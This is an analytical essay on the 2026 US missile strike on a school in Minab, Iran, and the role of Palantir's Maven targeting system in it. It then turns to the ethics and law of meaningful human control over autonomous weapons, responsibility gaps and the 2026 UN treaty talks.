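The software company Palantir built Maven, the American military's main decision-support system for targeting. It combines satellite pictures, radar and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets.

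According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as they could have managed without it. An increase like that multiplies mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 200 is misidentified because of outdated records, a command that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every two days, and a command that strikes 1,000 will hit about five a day.

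### Whether people or software were at fault

The military's preliminary inquiry quickly found that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Many people outside the military suspected that artificial intelligence was to blame.

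Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported on 18 March that the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs were at fault. They had missed the new walls and the separate entrance, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have examined the imagery more closely or searched the internet.

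His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, so much of his account describes how such targets are normally handled. The compound was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this, and if nobody did, it matters little what AI could have detected.

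By July it was clear that an analyst had recognised the school years earlier. A US official who knew about the inquiry told the Associated Press that this discovery had not been shared widely enough between agencies, and that the people developing targets did not know about the school. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders went ahead despite warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Cohen's sources are anonymous and critical of how Central Command handled the inquiry, but their account fits what the official told the Associated Press.

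It is still unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting, the optional check that the intelligence on a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but a review that uses only the official database can't reveal errors in that database.

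The September account comes from people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes, they said that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and Maven had cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes. These sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, though they may have had an interest in spreading the blame.

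The three accounts are more consistent than their headlines suggest. The error was in the database before Maven used it, Maven passed it on, and people accepted the result. The accounts leave open whether American forces would have hit the school without Maven. The compound was probably on the list already, and people had reviewed the building by hand without correcting the entry. But if staff had been able to prepare only a tenth as many targets, they might have left this building for another day or looked at it for longer. Nobody has published how highly Maven ranked it.

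### The civilian-harm staff

In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it drastically after he took charge. Wes Bryant, who had led its assessments of civilian harm, told Associated Press that the cuts ended the center's work updating no-strike lists. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

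A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That may be too strong. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was widely known to be out of date when he worked there, and the 2019 note had gone astray long before Hegseth arrived. A fully staffed office might have missed the school too. Still, Hegseth removed people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake, shortly before a campaign that depended on old data. Soon after the war began, he also complained about "stupid rules of engagement", according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, so his officers could hardly have thought he wanted caution.

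### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a first version in April. Central Command has held it since. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In public the military has conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes nearby. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in the summer said he did not think the United States had done it.

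Cohen reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out a detailed review after such a strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one. One of his sources attributed this to "damage control." The agency's previous director had lost his job after a similar review undermined Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official instead told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review and that the failures went back years. That might explain why the inquiry is slow, but not why only a handful of officers are allowed to see its findings, which commanders still striking Iran could have used.

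In June, senators tried to force publication by adding a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until he releases information about the school and the boat strikes (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date, and no disciplinary action had become public. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks.

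### Whether the strike was a war crime

In findings published on 17 September, the UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact," which rules out a stray missile or an attack aimed at something else. Officers apparently aimed at the building because they believed it was part of the base, so the finding does not mean that anyone decided to kill schoolchildren.

The mission nevertheless found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. It reasoned that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted wilfully, with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without good reason, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

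News reports differ on which crime the mission named. Anzalone quotes a passage about launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes one about "making a civilian object the object of an attack." The second seems to fit the strike better, since the missiles hit the location officers had targeted.

The war crime of attacking civilians normally requires intent. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, argues that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian buildings, but would be a war crime only if someone intentionally directed it against them with the required degree of knowledge. An officer who thinks he is attacking a naval facility lacks that intention. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The law also requires attackers to take constant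 care to spare civilians, so a state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

The argument is therefore about whether recklessness is enough. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* argues that any American is unlikely to be convicted, because intent is missing and the law does not punish this kind of negligence. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It considers the failures in this case so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the people who prepared the target at least consciously accepted the risk.

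After American forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) raised a difficulty with treating recklessness as intent. It argues that commanders often attack a lawful target knowing that civilians nearby will die, which the law permits if the harm is not excessive. If recklessness counted as intent, those commanders would be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians. A court might avoid this by asking separately whether the officer meant to hit the building and whether he was reckless about what it was. A commander who bombs a barracks beside a clinic did not mean to hit the clinic, so he would not be guilty of intentionally attacking it. The officers who planned the Minab strike did mean to hit the school building, so their case would depend on whether they were reckless about what it was.

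*Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) notes that the case for recklessness relies mainly on the rulings of international tribunals, although states have the main responsibility for trying war crimes. An American court-martial might not follow those rulings. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) suggests that a charge of neglect of duty under Article 92 of American military law would be more realistic. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty to verify the target and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school.

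The mission's finding also concerns the United States as a whole, and it rests on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. One analyst knew that the building was a school, and some commanders reportedly knew that their data were old, but perhaps nobody knew both. The combined knowledge of different people may show that a state was reckless without showing that any one of them was.

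### From the analyst to the launch crew

The analyst who recognised the school looked at the building and recorded the change, which the analyst in the invented clinic case failed to do. Making sure that the correction reached the target database would have been better, but the analyst may not have known that the two systems were not connected. The analyst had nothing to refuse, because nobody was asking for approval of a strike at the time.

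The people who ran the databases had years to fix them, without the time pressure of combat. A congressional watchdog had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder. They could have connected the analyst's tool to the target database, or at least told commanders how much information never reached the database. This responsibility is spread over several agencies and many years, as it was with the Patriot's identification system. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, says that targeting declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

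The officers who created the coordinates saw a record of a naval facility inside a Guard compound. Albergotti thinks that reviewers who did not compare recent pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt it. But the Pentagon's own manual told them to exercise due diligence, and this check would have been cheap. Ten minutes spent looking up each of 1,000 targets comes to

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 minutes,

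or 167 hours, about one working day for twenty people. Whether an individual officer is to blame for skipping the check depends on whether he had those ten minutes. If Maven had cut the work to minutes and his superiors expected that pace, FitzPatrick would probably excuse him, and would look instead at the people who had decided what to do with the time saved.

If Cohen's sources are right, the senior commanders probably deserve the most blame in the chain. They did not know that this building was a school. The warnings apparently covered potential targets in Iran generally, so they did not draw attention to any one of them. But the commanders knew enough to expect that some of their thousand targets were no longer what the database described, much as the Israeli officer B. could expect that some of his approvals were wrong. On Guerrero's view, that doubt was a reason to hold back.

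They could also have held back without losing much. Commanders have reason to attack an enemy's bases in the first hours of a war, before he can move his ships and weapons. But that reason is weaker for a building than for mobile missile launchers, particularly if the imagery behind the decision was seven years old, as the New York Times reported, and the United States had chosen the day the war began. No report suggests that a commander who asked for more time would have risked anything worse than his superiors' displeasure. Under Hegseth he might have lost his job, but that would not amount to duress.

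The launch crew knew the least. The Pentagon published pictures of its warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day, according to TIME (2026), but it has not identified the crew or disclosed what they were told. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a distant city can't see what it will hit. If their order consisted of coordinates and a time, they were in much the same position as the operator who destroyed the clinic from a hundred miles away, and they could presume that the order was lawful. They could have refused only by refusing to take part in the war at all. McMahan might say they should have refused if the war was unjust, but that argument doesn't depend on the school being hit.

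### What the human who made the final call knew

On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, told a conference that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The findings were unpublished, so this was his own assessment. He is very probably right, since Bloomberg's sources also describe Maven as informing a human decision, and Pentagon officials say it does not select targets by itself.

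His remark rules out one kind of responsibility gap, in which a machine attacks without anyone deciding that it should. It doesn't establish that the decision was good, or even informed. The person who approved the strike presumably saw a site that the records labelled as a Guard facility and that Maven had recommended. That person may also have known about the warnings, but nothing suggests that they knew about the 2019 note, the play area or the website. The approval did not meet DiNapoli's standard, which requires control to be informed as well as effective.

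A missileer with a valid launch order is also uninformed, but she has no way to find out more. The commander at Minab could have asked for vetting, a recent picture or an internet search, and still struck the building a day later if the records proved correct. Someone who could have informed himself and chose not to can't use his ignorance to show that he lacked control. The fact that a human made the decision is therefore more a reason to blame that person than a reason to trust the system.

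The accounts that blame people do not rule out a contribution from the software. Lawyers, Guns & Money raised the concern in March that AI-assisted tools might have "laundered" an old misclassification into an approved strike by making an outdated entry look like a new finding. Bloomberg's report of excessive trust in Maven makes this more plausible. An officer may be less likely to question the age of an entry when a modern system has put it on a ranked list of recommendations than when he reads it in a database from the 1980s. If so, Maven increased officers' confidence in the entry without giving them any new information about the building. Whoever trained those officers should have told them that a new recommendation could be based on old data.

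### The September hearing and Central Command's changes

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its report, that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. Summers (2026) similarly argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armies cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. Minab supports the witnesses' warning, but speed was only part of the problem, since people had years to correct the entry and did not.

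Central Command has since changed its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Staff must do more to review and refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. They also receive more information from public sources about civilian activity around a target. Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

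These changes are well suited to catching this kind of mistake. A program that compared the official entry with a public map or the school's website would probably have flagged the building, and it could have checked all 1,000 targets with little delay. Albergotti's claim that AI could have prevented the strike is more convincing for this version of Maven than for the one in use on 28 February.

But officers who trusted Maven's recommendations too much may also trust it too much when it raises no flag. Maven would not flag a village school that has no website and is not marked on any map, and a reviewer might take the lack of a flag as evidence that somebody had checked. Central Command could reduce this risk by showing the reviewer the date of the latest picture and which sources Maven had searched. Maven also still can't correct the military's official databases, so if an analyst notices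 that another barracks has become a school, someone will have to change the entry by hand.

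## Proposals to keep weapons under meaningful human control

A person approved the strike on the school in Minab and can be questioned about it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If such a weapon destroys a school, the officer who launched it can say that he didn't choose the school, and its designers can say that they didn't know where it would be used. Some philosophers conclude that nobody would be responsible. Most proposals for regulating these weapons try to prevent that by requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over them.

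### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about learning machines of every kind. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it, and she can control it only if she can predict how it will behave.
2. Some machines go on learning while people use them, so they come to follow rules that nobody wrote.
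3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what such a machine will do.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
5. Such machines will therefore sometimes cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
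2. It is unfair to blame the designers if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, or if they could not have foreseen what it would do.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less his orders determine whom it attacks.
4. It makes no sense to blame the weapon, which cannot suffer and which nobody can punish.
5. Nobody else is left, so armies should not use such weapons.

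Sparrow defends his first premise by arguing that an army owes even its enemies someone who will accept responsibility for killing them. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for their actions and whom their commanders cannot fully control. The comparison is awkward for his argument because most people would readily blame a commander who gave children rifles for what the children did with them.

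### Answering for the decision to deploy

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that unpredictability creates a moral responsibility gap, though he allows that there may be a legal one. He argues that politicians and commanders are responsible for the unjust harm that follows from using a weapon if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable and might kill many people. Matthias's first premise therefore seems too strict, because people can be to blame for a harm they could not predict exactly, as the case of the Israeli officer B. suggests.

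Miller's reply is weaker if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon. If a weapon never mistook a bus for a tank in 10,000 realistic trials and then did so in battle, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true when a well-built bridge collapses, and people still build bridges. Sparrow would answer that a bridge does not select its victims. However, existing weapons hardly do so in the sense his argument needs. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that they are usually assumed to match what their sensors detect against a target profile that people defined beforehand.

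The kind of responsibility that is missing also matters. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four kinds of gap distinguished by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody was in a position to prevent it. The bus accident leaves a culpability gap, which may be tolerable if someone must explain what went wrong and someone has the job of preventing a repetition.

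*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the Patriot shootings of 2003 as a real example of an accountability gap. That case was worse than the bus accident because officials could have repaired the identification system beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) prefers the term "control gap" and proposes closing it by building systems whose risks are acceptable instead of by finding someone to blame. Armies need to do both, since officers who expect to answer for a weapon have more reason to make it safe.

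### Responsibility held jointly

Sparrow considers the designer, the commander and the machine one at a time, whereas Miller argues that people who act together can be jointly responsible for what they do. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging and reports that the man may be burying a bomb. A drone crew films him, analysts correctly conclude that he is a terrorist laying a bomb, the crew's commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller considers the killing a joint action for which everyone who took part shares moral responsibility. He would extend this to the designers and manufacturers of an autonomous weapon if they, too, knew what it might do.

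In Miller's example, everyone shares an aim and the information is correct. The problem of many hands arises when people know different things, as they did before the strike on Minab. Calling their responsibility joint does not identify who should have passed on what he knew. But Miller also proposes that armies assign responsibilities to particular roles in advance, for instance in a weapon's operating procedures. An army could name the officer who must approve each update to a target profile and answer for the profile if it is out of date. That would not settle how much he was to blame for a particular death, but he could not claim afterwards that someone else was responsible for the profile.

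### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop once they are on their way, which he calls "off-the-loop" systems. He argues that the people who deploy such a weapon can still control it by setting limits beforehand. A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The deployers can also restrict where and when the weapon may attack, and what kind of object. If they choose these limits well, the weapon extends their will much as a long-range shell does.

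His example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home.

The choice of limits can matter more than the software. Suppose that the weapon searches 10 square kilometres of farmland. By day there is on average one working tractor for every 5 square kilometres, so the area contains two on average. By night there is one for every 500, so the average is 0.02. If the tractors are scattered at random, the chance that the area contains at least one is

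1 − e⁻² = 86% by day, and 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰² = 2% by night.

If the commander lets the weapon search 500 square kilometres at night, the average rises to one tractor and the chance to 63%. The weapon is the same each time, so if a commander chose the largest area and a farmer died, his orders would seem to have had a lot to do with the death.

This seems a good reply to Sparrow, but Wood assumes that everyone acts in good faith, and he rules out using weapons that keep learning during a mission. Those are the weapons that worried Matthias, so ruling them out avoids part of the problem.

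### How the idea of meaningful human control developed

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013 its co-founder Richard Moyes urged the British government to require such control over "individual attacks." Under the group's proposal, the people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

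The call for meaningful human control was more a demand on governments than a theory, and it did not specify how much information was adequate. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

Fischer and Ravizza ask what kind of control a person needs to be responsible. They imagine a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. The learner steers right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have steered right himself, so the car would have gone right in any case. But he did nothing, and she guided the car. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and think it is enough for responsibility. A person has it if the process that led to her action responds to reasons and is her own. The first condition means that she would act differently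 in at least some cases where she had good reason to. The second excludes hypnosis or a device secretly put in her brain.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for a machine and the people around it:

- **Tracking** adapts the requirement that the process respond to reasons. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the human and the machine together should be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances."
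- **Tracing** adapts the requirement that the process be a person's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what is morally at stake, and must be in a position to accept responsibility for what it does.

A system can be under human control without anyone operating it directly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that the human will behind a system may be that of a designer, a legislator or some other decision-maker, so it matters whose reasons the system tracks. In the Kabul strike, for example, the missile tracked the crew's immediate intention but not their larger purpose of stopping a bomber. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also reports an argument that the reasons must be good ones, not merely whatever motivates the person in charge. Otherwise, lowering Lavender's threshold because superiors wanted more targets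 would count as tracking human reasons very well.

### Applying the two conditions

An operator might have fifteen seconds to veto a shot at an object that her screen labels an enemy missile but that is actually a friendly aircraft. The tracking condition fails because the sensors have not detected that the aircraft is friendly and she has no other source of information, so neither she nor the machine can respond to this excellent reason not to fire. She also doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, because she knows what her button does but not when the software tends to go wrong. An engineer or a general might satisfy it if he understood the software's weaknesses and how crews were using it, and accepted responsibility for the result. Both conditions might well hold if the operator had the same button but two minutes to decide, a separate radar feed and training on the software's usual mistakes.

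The commander who sends the anti-tank weapon out at night cannot intervene once it has left. He satisfies tracing if he understands that it has trouble telling tractors from tanks and accepts responsibility for the area and hour he chose. Tracking is harder to judge. By choosing the night, he responded in advance to one reason not to attack, the presence of farmers. But if a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, the weapon will not respond and he cannot stop it. How serious this is depends on how long the weapon flies and how likely such a surprise is. It may matter little in a ten-minute attack on a moving column but a great deal in a two-day search.

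Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning the law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood thinks they ask too much. He imagines setting his thermostat to 72 degrees and being visited by a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous. The thermostat cannot detect the illness, but he still controls it and is at fault if he forgets to turn it up. Similarly, he says, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using that control with criminal negligence.

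Part of this disagreement disappears if tracking applies to the human and the machine together. A thermostat and a man who can reach its dial together respond to the colleague's illness, even though the thermostat alone does not. The gun is a harder case for Wood. The shooter is to blame if a bullet kills someone, but he had no control over where it landed, which is the control the victim would have cared about. A person can therefore be fully responsible for using a weapon that was not under meaningful control.

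### The standards compared

Unlike the philosophers, Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS, asked how people control the weapons they already have. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond the horizon sees only what sensors and computers show him, and a computer guides the missile, yet few people would say he lacks control. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles while a human supervises.

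Horowitz and Scharre reject the standards proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that even a thrown rock cannot be called back, and that a definition most weapons in history would fail cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomous ones. Their own standards require an informed and conscious decision, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon used by trained people.

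They also distinguish two views of the concept's purpose. Meaningful human control can be seen as a way to make sure that people obey the existing laws of war, or as an additional rule that would make a weapon without it illegal even if the weapon never broke any other law.

The American rules avoid the word "meaningful." Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a human to approve each target. Its safeguards include realistic testing, limits on how long a weapon operates, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching it off. Article 36 itself listed "appropriate" among the acceptable alternatives to "meaningful," so the choice of adjective probably matters less than the Pentagon's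 authority under the directive to decide what is appropriate.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests that command may be a better model than control when events move too fast for anyone to intervene. It proposes an "advance control directive," modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot speak. A commander would think the mission through beforehand and record what the weapon may do and who is responsible. This record would be much better evidence than a hurried click. But unlike a patient, the commander is deciding for strangers. Like a prime minister writing a letter of last resort, he must also decide without knowing the circumstances in which his instructions will take effect.

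| Standard | What people must know or do | May the weapon select its own target after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Know why each object is a target, start the attack, answer for it | Probably not |
| ICRAC (2014) | Know the area fully, have time to deliberate, be able to stop the attack | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre (2015) | Decide on enough information to ensure the attack is lawful | Yes, if they know the weapon and the area well |
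| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | Yes |
| Meaningful human command | Set instructions and responsibility beforehand | Yes, within the instructions |

Wood calls the strictest versions of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise," because nobody can control each attack by a weapon designed to attack without supervision. That is true, but it is no objection to someone who openly wants a ban. Human Rights Watch, for example, said in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control.

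### When the duty to verify a target ends

The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If a commander could finish verifying targets before launching an autonomous weapon, limits set in advance might be enough to comply with the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds that only humans may make such legal judgments, so when they activate the weapon, they must make these judgments for every strike it might carry out.

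Sari argues that a commander cannot fulfil the duty to verify a target before activating an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that this object is the one to attack. An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, so the commander has no particular object to confirm when activating it. Sari concludes that the duty lasts until the weapon has identified its target.

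He illustrates this with two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match a stored list of enemy systems, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon only has to recognise the signal, which is what makes the object a target. The SPICE-250 bomb recognises objects by their appearance. If an army sent it to search for artillery and air-defence vehicles, it would have to rely on learned visual features that stand in for the legally important facts. A decoy or a civilian vehicle of the right shape might share those features.

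Sari thinks the law permits an autonomous weapon to carry out the last step if it can do so well enough. But if a human could feasibly do it more reliably, a human must, other things being equal. An army may leave the whole task to the weapon only if the military disadvantage of waiting for a human would far outweigh the civilian lives saved.

This timing also affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, because nobody can estimate the harm before knowing what the weapon will attack and who is nearby. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its data back to a human, which is slow. It can make the judgment itself, which current systems cannot do well. Or its designers can make it break off its attack whenever civilians may be in danger, which limits its usefulness. The last option is the safest for civilians when a weapon has lost contact, provided it can recognise them.

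Sari's argument limits what Wood can claim. A commander who sets careful limits has done a great deal to verify the target, but not everything required. If he leaves the rest of the verification to a machine, he is responsible for having judged that the machine could do it.

### Objections to meaningful human control

Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase." Sari records similar complaints from diplomats about its successor in the UN talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which some said was too vague, meant different things to different delegations, and did not reflect any existing rule of law. The law of war already relies on words like "feasible" and "excessive," but soldiers and courts have had decades to work out what those mean. It would be better to make the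 requirement specific for each kind of weapon. For a Harpy, that could mean setting a maximum area and number of hours, setting a date by which someone must have checked the list of radar signals, and naming the officer who approved the mission.

A more practical worry is that a human check can be a formality. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who must press a button whenever a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human fires every shot without controlling the weapon in any useful sense. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that such a person is likely to end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

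But this objection applies to a bad kind of human control, which the word "meaningful" was added to exclude. An army could also test whether a check works by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the queue during exercises. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the check is worthless, and the commanders who keep using it know that. They can then give the reviewers more time or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

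People also make mistakes that a machine would not, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If a machine is more accurate than its operator, insisting on her approval may seem to put pride above civilian lives. But a less accurate reviewer can still improve the result. Suppose that 2% of the targets a machine proposes are wrong, while a human reviewer misjudges 5% of targets, lawful or not. If her errors are independent of the machine's, she misses only 5% of its mistakes. The share of proposals that lead to a wrong strike falls to

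0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%,

or one in a thousand, although she also stops about one correct strike in twenty. Like any second check, hers is worth little if automation bias or a lack of other sources makes it repeat the first. The argument from human error is therefore a good reason to give reviewers independent information, and only sometimes a reason to remove them. It is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where a delay may cost lives and there are usually few civilians in the way.

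Even an accurate machine cannot explain its actions to a dead man's family or decide that the war is no longer worth fighting. These are reasons to keep people responsible for using the weapon, but they do not show that a person must approve every shot.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023, the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chairman said the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

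The group's June 2026 draft, as Sari describes it, said that human judgment and control were needed to uphold the law but need not be constant or direct. It also said that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines." A treaty with that sentence would require states to make someone answerable for each weapon, but the person they chose would not deserve blame merely because the treaty held them answerable.

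The draft also required "assessment of legal obligations by a human." Delegations could read this to mean that a person must make every legal judgment, as the ICRC holds, or only that a person must be accountable for how a machine makes those judgments.

States disagree mainly about whether they need a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) sets out their positions. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing laws of war cover these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with national defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol, arguing that the old rules were not written for automated targeting.

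In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. By the middle of the treaty's Review Conference in November, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the conference's text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states still dispute. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol," which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements." At about two in the morning, the text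 still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions," but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold supports a treaty and bases some of his account on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST confirms the outcome. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward." It is a small step, since the group's earlier mandate was already to formulate elements of an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate." Løvold thinks that states which want binding rules will now have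 to pursue them elsewhere. They could agree on a treaty without the United States and Russia, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use these weapons.

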